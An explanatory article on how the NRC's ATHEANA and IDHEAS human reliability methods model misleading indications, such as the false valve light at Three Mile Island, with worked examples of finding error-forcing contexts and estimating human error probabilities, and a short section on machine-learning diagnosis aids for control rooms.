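# How ATHEANA and IDHEAS treat misleading indications and wrong machine-learning advice

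## Human reliability analysis and the problem of misleading indications

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people fail at tasks that a plant's safety depends on. Engineers developed most of it for nuclear power stations, where control-room crews have to bring the reactor to a safe state after a pump stops or a pipe breaks, and where serious accidents are too rare to count failures directly. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has sponsored several methods. Two of them, ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Error Analysis) and the IDHEAS family (Integrated Human Event Analysis System), deal with a case that older methods handled badly, in which a trained crew confidently takes the wrong action because its information is wrong. Machine-learning systems that advise crews might cause the same problem by giving wrong advice.

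### Probabilistic risk assessment and where people enter it

The estimates feed into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of accident sequences that gives each one a frequency. An analyst starts from an initiating event, say the loss of the pumps that supply the steam generators with water, and draws an event tree from it. The tree forks at each system that has to respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. To find how likely a system is to fail, the analyst builds a fault tree, which sets out the combinations of component failures that would disable it. Every path through the event tree is an accident sequence, and its frequency is a product:

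frequency of the sequence = frequency of the initiating event × P(first failure) × P(second failure, given the first) × …

In the scheme of the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a Level 1 assessment calculates the core damage frequency by adding up the frequencies of the sequences that damage the reactor core. A Level 2 assessment follows the same sequences to the release of radioactivity.

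Some of the failures in that product are human. A human failure event is an event in the PRA in which people fail to do what the plant needs or do something that harms it. The human error probability is the probability of such an event, or of one step in it, given the scenario. According to the NRC, analysts judge this probability from factors such as training, procedures and the conditions they expect during the event.

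The words "given the scenario" matter because the scenario can greatly change the probability of human error. Suppose, with invented figures, that feedwater fails once in ten years, that a relief valve then sticks open one time in a hundred, and that crews then wrongly shut off emergency cooling one time in a thousand. The sequence has a frequency of one in a million per year. Now suppose that the valve's indicator misleads the crew every time the valve sticks, and that half of all crews would shut off the cooling as a result. The frequency rises to five in ten thousand per year, even though the pumps and valves are as reliable as before.

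Cooper, Ramey-Smith and colleagues, in *A Technique for Human Error Analysis (ATHEANA)*, the 1996 report that introduced the method, distinguish the human failure event from the unsafe action, the specific thing done or left undone that produces it. Many different unsafe actions can produce the same human failure event. Their example is a valve that operators should open. An operator may skip the step in the procedure, or swap two digits of the valve's number and open a different valve. The crew may misunderstand the state of the plant and pick the wrong procedure, or may take the steps out of order because another order seems better. The PRA records each of these as "operator fails to open valve".

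All four are errors of omission, in the sense that the PRA records a needed action that nobody took in time. An error of commission is a wrong action, such as switching off a pump that the plant needs. The two terms describe what people did, not why, so a crew that misunderstands the plant's condition can make either kind of error.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 the core of Unit 2 at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partially melted. The accident is the standard example of a crew harming a plant while trying to protect it. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* ranks it as the most serious in the operating history of US commercial nuclear power, although the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on health.

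The reactor was a pressurized-water reactor, in which water carries heat from the core to the steam generators under pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer holds the pressure steady with a cushion of steam above its water, because steam compresses and water hardly does. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opens when the pressure climbs too high.

Shortly after 4 a.m. the main feedwater pumps stopped, and the turbine and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as designed. It should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open and coolant began to escape through it. In the control room the valve's indicator showed it closed. The NRC's *Representations of Selected Operational Events from an ATHEANA Perspective*, an appendix to the 2000 revision of the method, explains that the indicator showed the valve's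 "demanded" position, which depended only on whether the solenoid that controls the valve had power, and not its actual position. The power had been switched off to close the valve, so the indicator showed it closed while it was still open.

The high temperature in the pipe downstream of the valve was a second sign that the valve was open. But the crew knew that the valve had been leaking for some time and that the pipe usually ran hot, and the shift supervisor attributed the reading to heat left over from the valve's first, proper opening. Instruments recorded as much as 285°F in the pipe, well above the 200°F that one plant procedure gave as the sign of an open valve.

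The crew also had to judge how much water the system held, but no instrument measured the level in the reactor vessel. According to the NRC, the designers saw no need for one because the vessel was always full in normal operation. Operators instead inferred the amount of water from the level in the pressurizer. This works for most leaks, because the pressurizer level drops as the system loses water. But when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, pressure falls, the water around the core starts to boil, and the steam bubbles push water out of the reactor into the pressurizer. The pressurizer level then rises even though the system as a whole is losing water.

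Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure had started the high-pressure injection pumps, which added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute to the system. By 4:05 the pressurizer level was 363 inches and rising towards the procedural limit of 400. Operators stopped one pump and throttled the other to less than a tenth of the original flow. They feared "going solid", in which water fills the whole system, leaving no steam cushion, and the crew loses control of the pressure, which could break something. The operators had come from the Navy's nuclear programme, where this ranked among the worst conditions a plant could reach, and the NRC analysts judge that training at Three Mile Island had not displaced that belief. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut the flow, later testified that the rapidly rising level had led him to think the injection was excessive. The relief valve also appeared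 to be shut, so turning the pumps down was sensible given these indications.

Other evidence suggested a leak. Pressure was falling while the level rose, and the unit's technical superintendent said on arriving that morning that he had never seen that combination. A disc burst on the tank that collected the valve's discharge, and water gathered in the containment sump. Within minutes the crew also had more than a hundred alarms to sort through. At 5:14 the operators also began to shut down the coolant pumps, which were shaking badly because they were moving steam along with the water. Somebody stopped the leak at 6:22 by closing a backup valve, though who suggested it is still disputed. The crew did not restart injection until 7:20, by which time as much as two-thirds of the core had been above water. Recovery means noticing and correcting an error before it causes the harm modeled in the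 PRA. Here it came too late, and the NRC analysts credit it largely to people from outside the original crew.

The same analysts label the throttling of the injection an error of commission and a mistake, meaning that the operators did what they intended but misunderstood the situation. The accident probably also involved an error of omission. Two valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed, most likely because maintenance staff had failed to reopen them some 42 hours earlier. Operators found them after eight minutes, and the delay made little difference to the outcome. A PRA of the period could readily include the closed valves, but not the decision to turn off the injection.

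### Why early methods handled such actions poorly

Analysts using the early methods started from the procedures. They listed the actions an accident called for and estimated the chance that operators would miss each one or run out of time. Cooper and colleagues write that these methods treated the operator either as someone who reads procedures and turns switches or as someone who processes information under a deadline. When the crew at Three Mile Island throttled the pumps, they skipped no step in the procedures and were keeping within a limit the procedures set. An analyst looking for missed steps would therefore have overlooked the decision to throttle the pumps, which caused the damage.

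Modeling errors of commission is also difficult in practice, because an analyst can list every step of a procedure but not every wrong action a crew could take with the controls. The analyst needs some way to pick out the plausible ones. Cooper and colleagues reviewed the methods available in the mid-1990s and found that only a few had any scheme for finding human failures to include in the model, and that none concentrated on errors of commission.

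Early practice also based the estimate on the most ordinary version of each accident, although a single PRA scenario covers many plant states. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a control panel on which an operator must work several switches some distance apart. If the accident leaves time between the actions, the layout is adequate, and an analyst who looks only at that version will say so. In another version of the same scenario, the operator must do the actions almost at the same time and cannot get to them all. They argue that failures come mostly from such unusual versions, and much less from random slips in the ordinary one. They use the term "error-forcing context" for a combination of plant conditions and human factors that makes an unsafe action likely.

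Six months before Three Mile Island, the Lewis Commission reviewed the first comprehensive PRA of a nuclear plant and criticized it for ignoring the possibility that operators could make an accident worse. In 1995 the NRC's policy statement on PRA still listed errors of commission as an area where the methods were not fully developed. Plants had made major changes to procedures, training and hardware in between, but in July 1995 an NRC office reported 14 events over 41 months in which staff had inappropriately bypassed or defeated automatic safety features. With roughly 110 reactors licensed in the country at the time, that is about one event for every 27 reactor-years, counting only the events the office identified.

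One bypass of this sort, at Crystal River 3 in Florida in December 1991, also began with a faulty valve indicator. A spray valve that lowers pressure in the pressurizer stuck partly open while its lights showed it closed. Pressure fell, and the operators could not find out why. Expecting to regain control of the pressure, they went against their procedures and blocked the automatic safety systems for six minutes, until supervisors in the control room told them to remove the block. The pressure stopped falling when the crew closed a second valve on the spray line, which a supervisor had suggested might help. According to the NRC analysts, the shift-change briefing had mentioned trouble with the spray valve's indicator.

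Such cases continued into the 2010s. *Command and Control* (Lochbaum, 2016), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry's safety record, describes one at the Millstone plant in Connecticut in October 2015. A relief valve opened in the cooling system of a reactor that was already shut down, and the pressurizer level dropped. The operators took this for the normal shrinkage of cooling water. They checked the tank into which a leak would drain, but the inflow had raised the pressure there, which pushed down the float of the level gauge and made it read below empty. They took about three hours to recognise the leak. At Seabrook in New Hampshire in 2012, two gauges of the same water level disagreed by about a foot. Operators decided that the one showing too little water had failed, and discovered five weeks later that the other one had.

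The Seabrook gauge is a reminder that crews can also err by rejecting a true reading, as they did with the pipe temperature at Three Mile Island. None of these histories can supply an error rate, because investigators write up the cases where a misleading display led to trouble, and a crew that sees through one in half a minute leaves little to study. The record is good evidence that serious errors tend to arise in misleading situations, but much weaker evidence of the human error probability, which is the fraction of crews that would err in a given situation.

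### From ATHEANA to IDHEAS

The NRC's project to build a better method began at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the early 1990s with a study of human performance while reactors are shut down. Cooper and colleagues first described ATHEANA in a 1996 report, presenting it as a preliminary proof of concept tried on a few fairly simple scenarios. The NRC issued a revised and much fuller version in 2000, with the analyses of Three Mile Island and Crystal River among its appendices, and published a user's guide in 2007.

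The IDHEAS reports followed from 2016 on. The first described the psychological research on which the new methods would be based. IDHEAS-ECA, published in 2020, is intended for assessing particular events and plant conditions. An analyst using it calculates the error probability from features of the situation, including the reliability of the information. A general methodology for all the IDHEAS methods appeared in 2021. ATHEANA remains the more developed method for finding misleading situations, while IDHEAS offers a more explicit way to calculate an error probability.

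### Diagnosis aids and their use in 2026

A diagnosis aid is a machine-learning system that identifies what is happening in the plant or recommends what to do, and leaves the action to the operators. Its inputs are largely the signals that already drive the control-room displays, including pressures, temperatures, water levels, flows, valve positions and active alarms, usually covering the last few minutes as well as the present. Because real accidents are rare, developers train these systems mostly on plant simulator runs. The output may be a single fault with a score, a short ranked list of possible faults, or a recommended procedure or action.

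The crew might see as little as one extra panel on a screen. It might name a ruptured tube in steam generator B, give a score of 0.92, list the three readings that most influenced the diagnosis, and point to the matching procedure. The operators would compare this with their own assessment of the plant and decide what to do. An aid built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, would take in alarm messages and procedure text and return its diagnosis in sentences. If Three Mile Island had had either type of aid, the aid's inputs would probably have included the relief valve's "demanded" position.

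*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) surveys where artificial intelligence could be used in a nuclear plant. Bye works at the Halden project, an international research programme in Norway that studies how operators and control rooms work together. He distinguishes uses inside the control loop from uses outside it. The control loop consists of the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time, including the operators. Outside the loop, utilities already routinely use machine learning to monitor the condition of equipment, and engineers use language models to search and sort event reports.

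Bye describes possible control-room aids that would filter the flood of alarms during a disturbance, help operators diagnose the plant, and run procedures partly automatically. On diagnosis he mostly raises questions, such as whether the system should offer hypotheses for the crew to explore or a final answer, and whether it would have to be right every time. He names no plant with a diagnosis aid installed, and recommends that developers test any such system with operators under simulated conditions before a plant adopts it. His paper is one researcher's overview and does not survey plants, so there could be a trial it does not mention. But it indicates that specialists in the field still regarded these aids as a subject for research in July 2026.

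Bye also describes a less obvious route into the control loop, in which a tool that engineers use offline to search past events could be connected to a system that advises the control room, or to a remote centre whose experts can act on the plant directly. He argues that in either case regulators should treat the tool as they would any advisory system inside the control loop.

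## Finding error-forcing contexts with ATHEANA

### Plant conditions and human factors together

An error-forcing context combines plant conditions with human factors, which analysts also call performance-shaping factors. The plant conditions may include equipment out of service, valves in unusual positions, instruments that give wrong readings, and pressures or levels that change in ways the crew never saw in training. The human factors include procedures, training, supervision, staffing, stress and the layout of the control room. ATHEANA's premise is that serious errors during an accident come mostly from plant conditions and human factors acting together. For example, a light that can show the wrong valve position may do no harm for years while the valve works, but once the valve sticks, the crew depends on the light being right.

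The NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000), the full account of the method, says that the context of a serious error "virtually forces operators to fail". The NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007) has a milder definition, in which the context only makes unsafe actions more likely. This difference affects what the analyst must estimate. If almost any crew would err in the situation, the main unknown is how often it arises. If the situation only raises the chance of error, the analyst must also judge what share of crews would err.

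Some evidence for the premise comes from incident reviews. In one set of 11 events that human actions had significantly affected, eight were strongly influenced by unusual plant conditions that the procedures did not cover. Simulator instructors have also found that they can make crews fail by combining particular plant conditions with a particular mindset. Neither finding shows how often crews succeed in equally awkward conditions. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) gives better evidence on this. It put crews from two plants, up to 11 from each, through two simulated emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover. According to the NRC, about 10 percent of the crews never worked out what was happening. Most crews therefore reached the right diagnosis eventually, even in scenarios designed to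 be difficult, which suggests that a context must be much worse than confusing to count as error-forcing.

The NRC analysts think that operators who take unsafe actions have almost always been "set up" by their circumstances. They mostly avoid the phrase "human error", partly because many people think it implies blame.

### The pressurizer leak and the error mechanisms

In a hypothetical pressurized-water reactor, the feedwater pumps stop, the reactor shuts down, and pressure rises until the relief valve on top of the pressurizer opens. The valve then sticks open, but its indicator light shows it closed. As at Three Mile Island, the water level in the pressurizer rises while the reactor loses water. The injection pumps have started automatically, and the crew is tempted to throttle them to keep the pressurizer from filling. The right response is to leave the pumps running and close the backup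 valve on the relief line.

The NRC uses the term "error mechanisms" for the mental processes through which a context like this produces an unsafe action. Most are useful habits. For example, an experienced operator recognises a familiar pattern and acts on it quickly, which works well until an event only resembles one the operator knows.

Operators continually update a mental picture of the plant, which the NRC calls a situation model, and use it to predict what the instruments should do next. They also use it to decide where to look, since a control room displays more than anyone can watch. A reading that fits the model makes them more confident in it. In the example, operators have little reason to check the discharge pipe of a valve that appears to be closed.

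People build their picture of the situation from a first explanation, which tends to be an event they have met often or recently, or one whose textbook symptom matches the reading in front of them. The textbook symptom of a small leak is a falling pressurizer level, so a rising level suggests too much water. The injection pumps, which have just started automatically, are an obvious source.

Operators then tend to look for evidence that supports this explanation and not for evidence against it, which is known as confirmation bias. The NRC analysts found a strong case of it at Crystal River 3, the plant with the stuck spray valve. The crew decided early that pressure was falling because the reactor water was cooling and shrinking. They took the falling pressure, the lights showing two valves closed and reports of steam flow elsewhere in the plant as confirmation, and the whole crew accepted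 the snap judgement without question.

Tunnel vision, which the NRC calls a fixation error, is the failure to revise one's understanding of a situation when new evidence arrives. An unfamiliar emergency quickly uses up operators' limited attention, so they take mental shortcuts. One of the most common is to stop analysing once they have a diagnosis, when a fuller look at the readings might have pointed to a similar but rarer event.

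Crews can also notice contrary evidence and discount it. According to the NRC, operators are likely to ask whether their current picture already explains a reading, whether the instrument is probably at fault, and whether the value is normal for the plant's current state. If the answer to any of these is yes, they usually stop investigating. In the example, the crew is not worried by the hot discharge pipe because the valve opened a few minutes ago and the pipe would still be warm. Operators at Oconee 3 in South Carolina dismissed stronger evidence in March 1991, when the reactor was shut down and its water was draining into the emergency sump through a wrongly isolated line. They suspected that the falling level reading was false and thought two high-level alarms in the sump might have come from someone washing down the area.

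Conflicting goals also push operators towards the wrong action. Emergency injection is necessary in a leak, but too much can fill the pressurizer, so operators have to weigh the two dangers. At Salem 1 in New Jersey in April 1994, a false signal started injection and the operators failed to control the flow. After more than half an hour, the pressurizer was full and its relief valves were opening repeatedly. A crew that knows about this event has another reason to throttle the pumps when the pressurizer level rises.

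A misleading indication can trigger all of these mechanisms. It does the most harm when it comes early, because the crew bases its first explanation on it and later evidence then has to overcome that belief. Researchers whose work the NRC draws on call this a "garden path problem". The example contains two misleading indications of different kinds. The valve light is false, and testing it would reveal the fault. The pressurizer level reading is accurate, so checking the gauge would reveal no fault, but the crew wrongly infers from the high level that the reactor is full.

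### The team and its preparation

The search needs knowledge that no single analyst has, so the NRC recommends a team. A human reliability analyst leads it, serves as its expert on psychology, and trains the other members. These are a PRA analyst, preferably the one responsible for the accident sequences; an instructor who trains crews on the simulator; a senior reactor operator; and a specialist in thermal hydraulics, the study of how heat and water move through the plant. Before starting, the team reviews at least two real events and talks through an existing ATHEANA analysis.

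The team also collects the plant's history, including incident reports, temporary procedures, instruments with a record of faults, and the gauges operators rely on most and why they rely on them. From this it lists its sources and contacts and writes notes on any actions or situations that look troublesome. At the imaginary plant, the team notes that the relief valve has seeped for months and that its discharge pipe is always warm.

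### From the issue to the unsafe action

The 2000 version of ATHEANA has ten steps. The first eight make up the search for error-forcing contexts, and the last two estimate the probability of the human failure event and add it to the PRA.

In step 1 the team defines the issue. The regulator, the utility or anyone else concerned about human performance may raise it, and the team restates it in terms of risk. At the imaginary plant, the issue is whether crews might cut back emergency injection while the reactor is losing water. In step 2 the team sets the scope by choosing which initiating events, systems and functions to prioritize. Here it covers only small leaks at full power and the high-pressure injection system, and records what it has left out. The NRC advises analysts to do both steps explicitly, because earlier PRA teams wasted considerable effort when they did not.

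In step 3, the team describes the base case, the version of the accident that operators expect. The thermal-hydraulics specialist calculates realistically how pressure, level, temperature and flow change with time, and the operator and the instructor judge how familiar the result would be to crews. The base case at the imaginary plant is a break of about three inches in a pipe carrying reactor water, similar to the reference case in the NRC's worked example of a small leak. Pressure and pressurizer level fall together, injection starts, and water collects in the containment sump. The crew recognises a leak and leaves the pumps running until pressure and level have recovered. The team records this as a timeline, with curves for the readings the crew would see.

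In step 4 the team names the human failure events and the unsafe actions that could produce them. It works from the functions that the plant needs during the accident and the ways in which equipment can fail to provide them. The NRC lists four general ways in which operators can disable something the plant needs:

- turning off equipment that is running
- bypassing the signals that start equipment automatically
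- changing the plant's configuration so as to defeat protective interlocks
- using up or diverting a resource such as stored water

Injection fails if the pumps never start, stop too early or deliver too little. The team therefore defines the human failure event as "operators leave the reactor with too little injection during a small leak". It lists three unsafe actions that could cause this event, all errors of commission: blocking the automatic start, stopping the pumps, and throttling them. The list is provisional because the PRA will include a human failure event only if the team can find a plausible and likely reason for people to cause it. The operator and the instructor both think throttling is the most likely of the three because it feels like fine control rather than switching off a safety system.

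### Weaknesses in knowledge and procedures

In Step 5, the team prepares for the search by identifying where crews would be vulnerable if the accident did not follow the base case. It examines what operators expect and how much that expectation depends on a narrow set of training exercises. It divides the timeline into periods and notes what would occupy the crew in each. It records the informal rules and habits that operators follow, few of which appear in any manual. It also maps the emergency procedures as a flowchart and marks the steps that are ambiguous or could lead someone to turn off a needed function. The NRC regards the mapping as the only time-consuming part of this step.

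At the imaginary plant, the instructor reports that every simulated leak in recent years was a pipe break in which the pressurizer level fell. The operator describes an informal rule never to let the pressurizer fill. In the flowchart, the team finds a step that allows the crew to reduce injection when the level is above a set value and the reactor water is far enough below its boiling point. The second condition would save the plant in a leak from the top of the pressurizer if crews checked it, but the instructor has seen hurried crews read the level and assume the other condition was met. The team records all this in a table of weaknesses arranged by period and attaches the marked flowchart.

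In the 2007 guide, the team also reviews the human factors at this stage, judging whether each would help or hinder the crew in the accident under study. In the 2000 version, the team does most of that work after finding its deviation scenarios.

### The search for deviation scenarios

Step 6 of ATHEANA, the search for deviation scenarios, has no real counterpart in earlier methods. A deviation scenario is a plausible departure from the conditions that the PRA normally assumes, one that could mislead the crew or cause them problems. The plant may behave physically in an unexpected way. Events may run faster or slower than in training, or in a different order. The accident may start from a partial failure in a supporting system, such as electrical power or compressed air, which produces confusing symptoms. Instruments may also fail and hide what is happening.

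PRA analysts often model the most demanding version of an accident and regard the model as conservative. This is usually the version that demands the most of the equipment, for example by requiring the most pumps to start in the shortest time. The NRC points out that it may not be the hardest version for the operators. A stuck relief valve, for instance, may require less from the pumps than a larger break but be much harder to recognise.

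The team runs four overlapping searches. The first borrows from the hazard and operability study, in which engineers apply a set of guide words to each part of a process. The analysts ask what would happen if the leak in the base case were larger, smaller, faster or slower, and whether any reading would then move in an unexpected direction. At the imaginary plant, a smaller pipe break only makes the level fall more slowly. When the team asks whether anything could make the level rise, the thermal-hydraulics specialist suggests a leak at the top of the pressurizer.

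In the second search, analysts check whether the deviation would send the crew down the wrong branch at any decision point in the procedures. The step that allows the crew to reduce injection is an obvious candidate, because the level condition is met even though the reactor is short of water.

In the third search, the team traces dependencies between the equipment and the systems that support it. It finds that the valve's light, like the one at Three Mile Island, shows the command sent to the valve and not its position, so whenever the valve sticks open, the light wrongly indicates that it is closed. An analyst who treated the stuck valve and the false light as independent failures and multiplied their small probabilities would greatly underestimate how often they occur together.

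The fourth search works in reverse to catch what the others missed. The analysts start with a catalogue of operator habits and error types, pick those that would lead to the unsafe action, and look for plant conditions that would trigger them. Starting from the habit of cutting injection when the level is high, the team finds the same leak again. It also considers a level gauge that reads falsely high during an ordinary pipe break. The team notes this idea but drops it because the imaginary plant has several independent level gauges, so the crew could see a single faulty gauge disagree with the others.

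The NRC's 2007 guide makes screening scenarios a separate task. In 2000, NRC staff had acknowledged that analysts needed a better way to screen scenarios before studying them in detail, and that ATHEANA's results needed to be more repeatable. Both problems arise because the search depends on the team's imagination and knowledge of the plant. The four searches make it more systematic, but a second team might still find different scenarios.

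Only the leak from the top of the pressurizer remains. The NRC's worked example of a small leak includes a deviation of the same type, a break in the pressurizer's steam space. The team at the imaginary plant writes its scenario next to the base case to show which readings would mislead a crew.

| Reading | Base case: pipe break | Deviation: relief valve stuck open |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor pressure | Falls | Falls |
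| Pressurizer level | Falls | Rises |
| Relief valve light | Closed, correctly | Closed, wrongly |
| Valve's discharge pipe | Warm, as usual | Hot |
| Containment sump | Fills early | Fills only after the tank that collects the discharge overflows |
| Margin below boiling | Shrinks, then recovers with injection | Shrinks, and disappears if the crew cuts injection |

The falling pressure, the hot pipe and the shrinking margin below boiling, all listed in the last column, could reveal the leak fairly early. A crew that looked at all three and took them seriously would probably leave the pumps alone, so the scenario is not yet strongly error-forcing.

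### Complicating factors

In step 7 the team asks what other plant or working conditions could make the deviation harder to recognise. These include further equipment failures, faulty indicators, inherently confusing physical behaviour, and weaknesses in training, staffing or the control room's layout. The team goes back to the table and asks what might stop each revealing reading from exposing the deviation.

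The crew has seen a warm discharge pipe on every shift for months because of the seeping valve noted earlier, so it has a ready reason to ignore a hot one. The display for the margin below boiling is on a back panel, and someone has to leave the main controls to read it. The reactor has also just shut down, which normally lowers the pressure for a while as the water cools. With these conditions added, the crew has an innocent explanation for two of the three readings and cannot see the third from the main controls, while the rising level is in front of everyone.

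The team could add more factors, such as a short-handed night shift or a second failed pump. Each one makes the error more likely but the whole combination rarer, so a very long list describes an accident that will almost never happen. The NRC advises analysts to decide how many factors to include while they estimate the probabilities, moving back and forth between the two tasks. The team at the imaginary plant stops at the seeping valve and the back panel because both are permanent features, so including them doesn't make the event rarer. The team then writes a revised description of the scenario with its full error-forcing context.

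The 2007 guide has nine steps, with no separate step for complicating factors. The analyst reviews the human factors in step 5, before the deviation scenarios, and goes straight from those scenarios to recovery.

### Recovery

A human failure event covers only errors that nobody corrects in time, so each one contains at least two unsafe actions, the original error and the failure to correct it. In step 8, the team extends the timeline past the moment when the crew throttles the pumps and lists every new alarm, symptom or arrival that might change the crew's minds. If the team can be certain that the crew would recover, it stops analyzing that event.

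Several cues follow at the imaginary plant. The tank that collects the valve's discharge overflows, and water appears in the containment sump. The coolant pumps begin to vibrate as steam forms in the water. At some point a relief supervisor arrives. For each cue, the team records when it would appear and how a crew convinced that the reactor was too full would probably interpret it. Such a crew could attribute the full tank to the valve's first, proper opening and might treat the vibration as a pump problem.

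The NRC sharply criticizes analysts who treat the chance of recovery as independent of the original error. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crew would miss any one of three cues one time in ten. If the misses were independent, the crew would miss all three one time in a thousand. But a crew that misses the first cue probably does so because it is sure of the wrong explanation, which makes the next cue easier to dismiss. If the chance of missing each of the later cues rises to one in two, the crew misses all three one time in forty, or 25 times as often.

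This is also a reason to give more weight to information from outside the control room team. At Oconee, as at Three Mile Island and Crystal River, people other than the operators at the controls prompted the correction. Technicians inside the Oconee containment reported that the water level really was falling and that radiation was rising. By then the plant had lost about 14,000 gallons of water to the sump and the containment floor. The reactor was without its normal cooling for about 18 minutes.

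The team at the imaginary plant cannot be sure that a relief supervisor would arrive in time or would doubt the crew's account, so it keeps the event and estimates its probability. A team can also stop before this estimate and use the description as it stands. In an early trial of ATHEANA, the analysts found a scenario that looked likely to trouble operators, and the plant added it to its crew training without anyone calculating its contribution to the risk of core damage.

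## Putting a number on an error-forcing context

To add its stuck-valve scenario to the PRA, the team at the imaginary plant needs a probability. It has to estimate how often a small leak takes this form, and how often a crew facing it would throttle the pumps and fail to correct the mistake in time.

### The formula

In its 2007 guide the NRC multiplies these two estimates for each context and adds up the products:

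P(HFE | S) = Σᵢ P(EFCᵢ | S) × P(UA | EFCᵢ, S)

HFE is the human failure event, S is the accident scenario in the PRA, EFCᵢ is one of the contexts in which that scenario can occur, and UA is the unsafe action. The vertical bar means "given". The result is an average of the error probabilities in each context, weighted by how often the context arises.

Although EFC stands for error-forcing context, the sum also includes the nominal context, the ordinary version of the accident that the PRA assumes. Leaving it out would miss every error that crews make in ordinary conditions. The contexts must also cover the whole scenario without overlapping, so that their probabilities add up to one.

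Where several unsafe actions can cause the same human failure event, the analyst adds up the products for each action as well:

P(HFE | S) = Σⱼ Σᵢ P(EFCᵢ | S) × P(UAⱼ | EFCᵢ, S)

In the NRC's example, a plant has lost all feedwater, so operators must cool the core by injecting water and releasing it through relief valves. In 90 percent of cases the accident unfolds as expected. In the other 10 percent, extra equipment failures and alarms distract the crew. The probability that operators fail to start the cooling is 0.01 in the ordinary context and 0.1 in the harder one. The probability that they start it but stop too early is 0.0001 in the ordinary context and 0.01 in the harder one. Weighted by how often each context occurs, the total probability of failure is about 0.02, and the harder context accounts for more than half of it.

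The NRC's 2000 version had a third factor, the probability that nobody corrects the error in time. Under the 2007 guide, the experts account for recovery when they estimate the error probability. This makes it harder to treat recovery as independent of the error, a practice the NRC had criticized.

### How often the context arises

Estimating the probability of a context is the more familiar half of the problem, because PRA analysts already estimate how often equipment fails. In 2000 the NRC ranked the sources of information for this estimate, with statistics from operating experience first. Analysts start with the plant's own trip history, failure records and maintenance logs, then use industry data if those are too sparse. Engineering calculations come next, followed by experts' numerical estimates and finally their qualitative judgments, which the team has to turn into numbers.

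Some human factors are certain to be present once the plant conditions occur, so their probability is 1. At the imaginary plant, these include the back-panel display, the warm discharge pipe and the false light, so the team only has to estimate what fraction of small leaks come from a stuck relief valve. Other factors vary from one accident to the next, and records may show how often they occur. For example, records may show what share of operating hours fall in the early morning.

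The NRC's 2007 guide gives an example with factors that vary from one accident to the next. A valve that releases steam to the atmosphere sticks open, and someone has to go onto the turbine building's roof to isolate it within 30 minutes. Snow or ice covers the roof for about a quarter of the year. About a fifth of the crews work through the procedures so methodically that they would send someone 10 to 15 minutes later than the others. Both conditions are present in 5 percent of such accidents (0.25 × 0.2).

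### How often crews err in it

The 2000 version of ATHEANA gave only rough guidance on estimating the probability of an unsafe action given the context. If the context was so compelling that the unsafe action was "virtually certain", the NRC recommended an initial estimate of 0.5. If the context made the error no more likely than usual, analysts were to use whatever method the existing probabilistic risk assessment used. Most contexts fall between these extremes. For these, the NRC preferred the judgment of the plant's operator trainers, who may have seen a steady fraction of crews make the same error in the simulator. Trainers could also run the scenario with several crews.

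If neither was possible, analysts could use a modeling method such as HEART, an older technique that gives standard failure probabilities for types of task and adjusts them for working conditions. The figure of 0.5 for a virtually certain error is odd, but it is too low by at most a factor of two. The in-between cases are much more uncertain, because the true probability could be anywhere between the ordinary error probability and 1.

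### The expert elicitation in the 2007 guide

The NRC's 2007 guide replaced this advice with a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts. It recommends a panel of three to six people, which must include operators if at all possible. Trainers are especially useful because they have watched many crews in many situations. Procedure writers, engineers and PRA analysts can fill the other places. A facilitator, who may come from the PRA team, runs the session and must know the common biases in judging probabilities.

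The facilitator gathers the experts, in one room if possible, and explains the context and the unsafe action in detail. The wording of the question matters because an operator asked for the probability of failing to start a needed pump will explain why that could never happen. The NRC suggests describing the situation up to that point, giving the operator the readings, and asking "What will you do now?"

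The experts then present their evidence before anyone gives a number. The facilitator requires each expert to state and justify their own evidence, so that nobody just defers to a more senior colleague, and challenges anyone who draws a conclusion from only part of the information. The group then confirms the evidence, aiming to agree on the relevant facts even if their numbers later differ.

Each expert next estimates the error probability and a distribution around it, starting from a set of reference probabilities in the guide called calibration points. The facilitator asks for the highest and lowest plausible values before the middle one, because people who start from a central figure tend to stay too close to it. As a check, the facilitator can ask whether the true value is as likely to lie between the expert's 25th and 75th percentiles as outside them. An expert who thinks it more likely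 to lie outside has made the distribution too narrow.

The distribution accounts for random variation among crews and circumstances, which remains even within a carefully defined context, and for the experts' limited knowledge of how people behave in it. The group then builds a consensus estimate with its own distribution and repeats the process for every other probability the analysis needs. Finally, the team checks that the results make sense together and documents how it reached them.

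Many other methods give each human factor a fixed multiplier and treat the factors as independent. In ATHEANA, experts judge the whole combination at once, so they can give a back-panel display more weight when the crew is already sure of its diagnosis. The drawback, as the NRC acknowledges, is that no fixed rule produces the number, so an outsider can see where it came from only if it is thoroughly documented.

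### The pressurizer leak

Using invented figures, suppose the team at the imaginary plant finds that 5 percent of small leaks come from a stuck relief valve with a false light. The experts judge that 30 percent of crews would throttle the pumps in that situation and not correct the error in time. In all other small leaks, 1 percent of crews would do so.

| Form of the leak | Share of small leaks | Crews that err | Product |
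|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve stuck open, light shows closed | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0150 |
| All other small leaks | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0095 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0245 |

The human error probability is 0.0245, and 61 percent of it comes from the rare form of the leak. An analyst who studied only the ordinary form would have reported 0.01. With the rare form making up 5 percent of leaks, it accounts for most of the error probability as long as more than 19 percent of crews err in it.

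A rare context can matter far more than this. In another of the NRC's illustrations, an accident sequence with an ordinary error probability of 0.005 has a frequency of 5 in 100 million per year. Half of these accidents involve distracting alarms, and a quarter of the crews are slow and methodical. If the error probability is 0.3 when both conditions hold, that combination alone contributes 37.5 in 100 million per year, more than seven times the original figure. The NRC notes that the benefit depends on whether analysts can usually find contexts like this that are not too unlikely.

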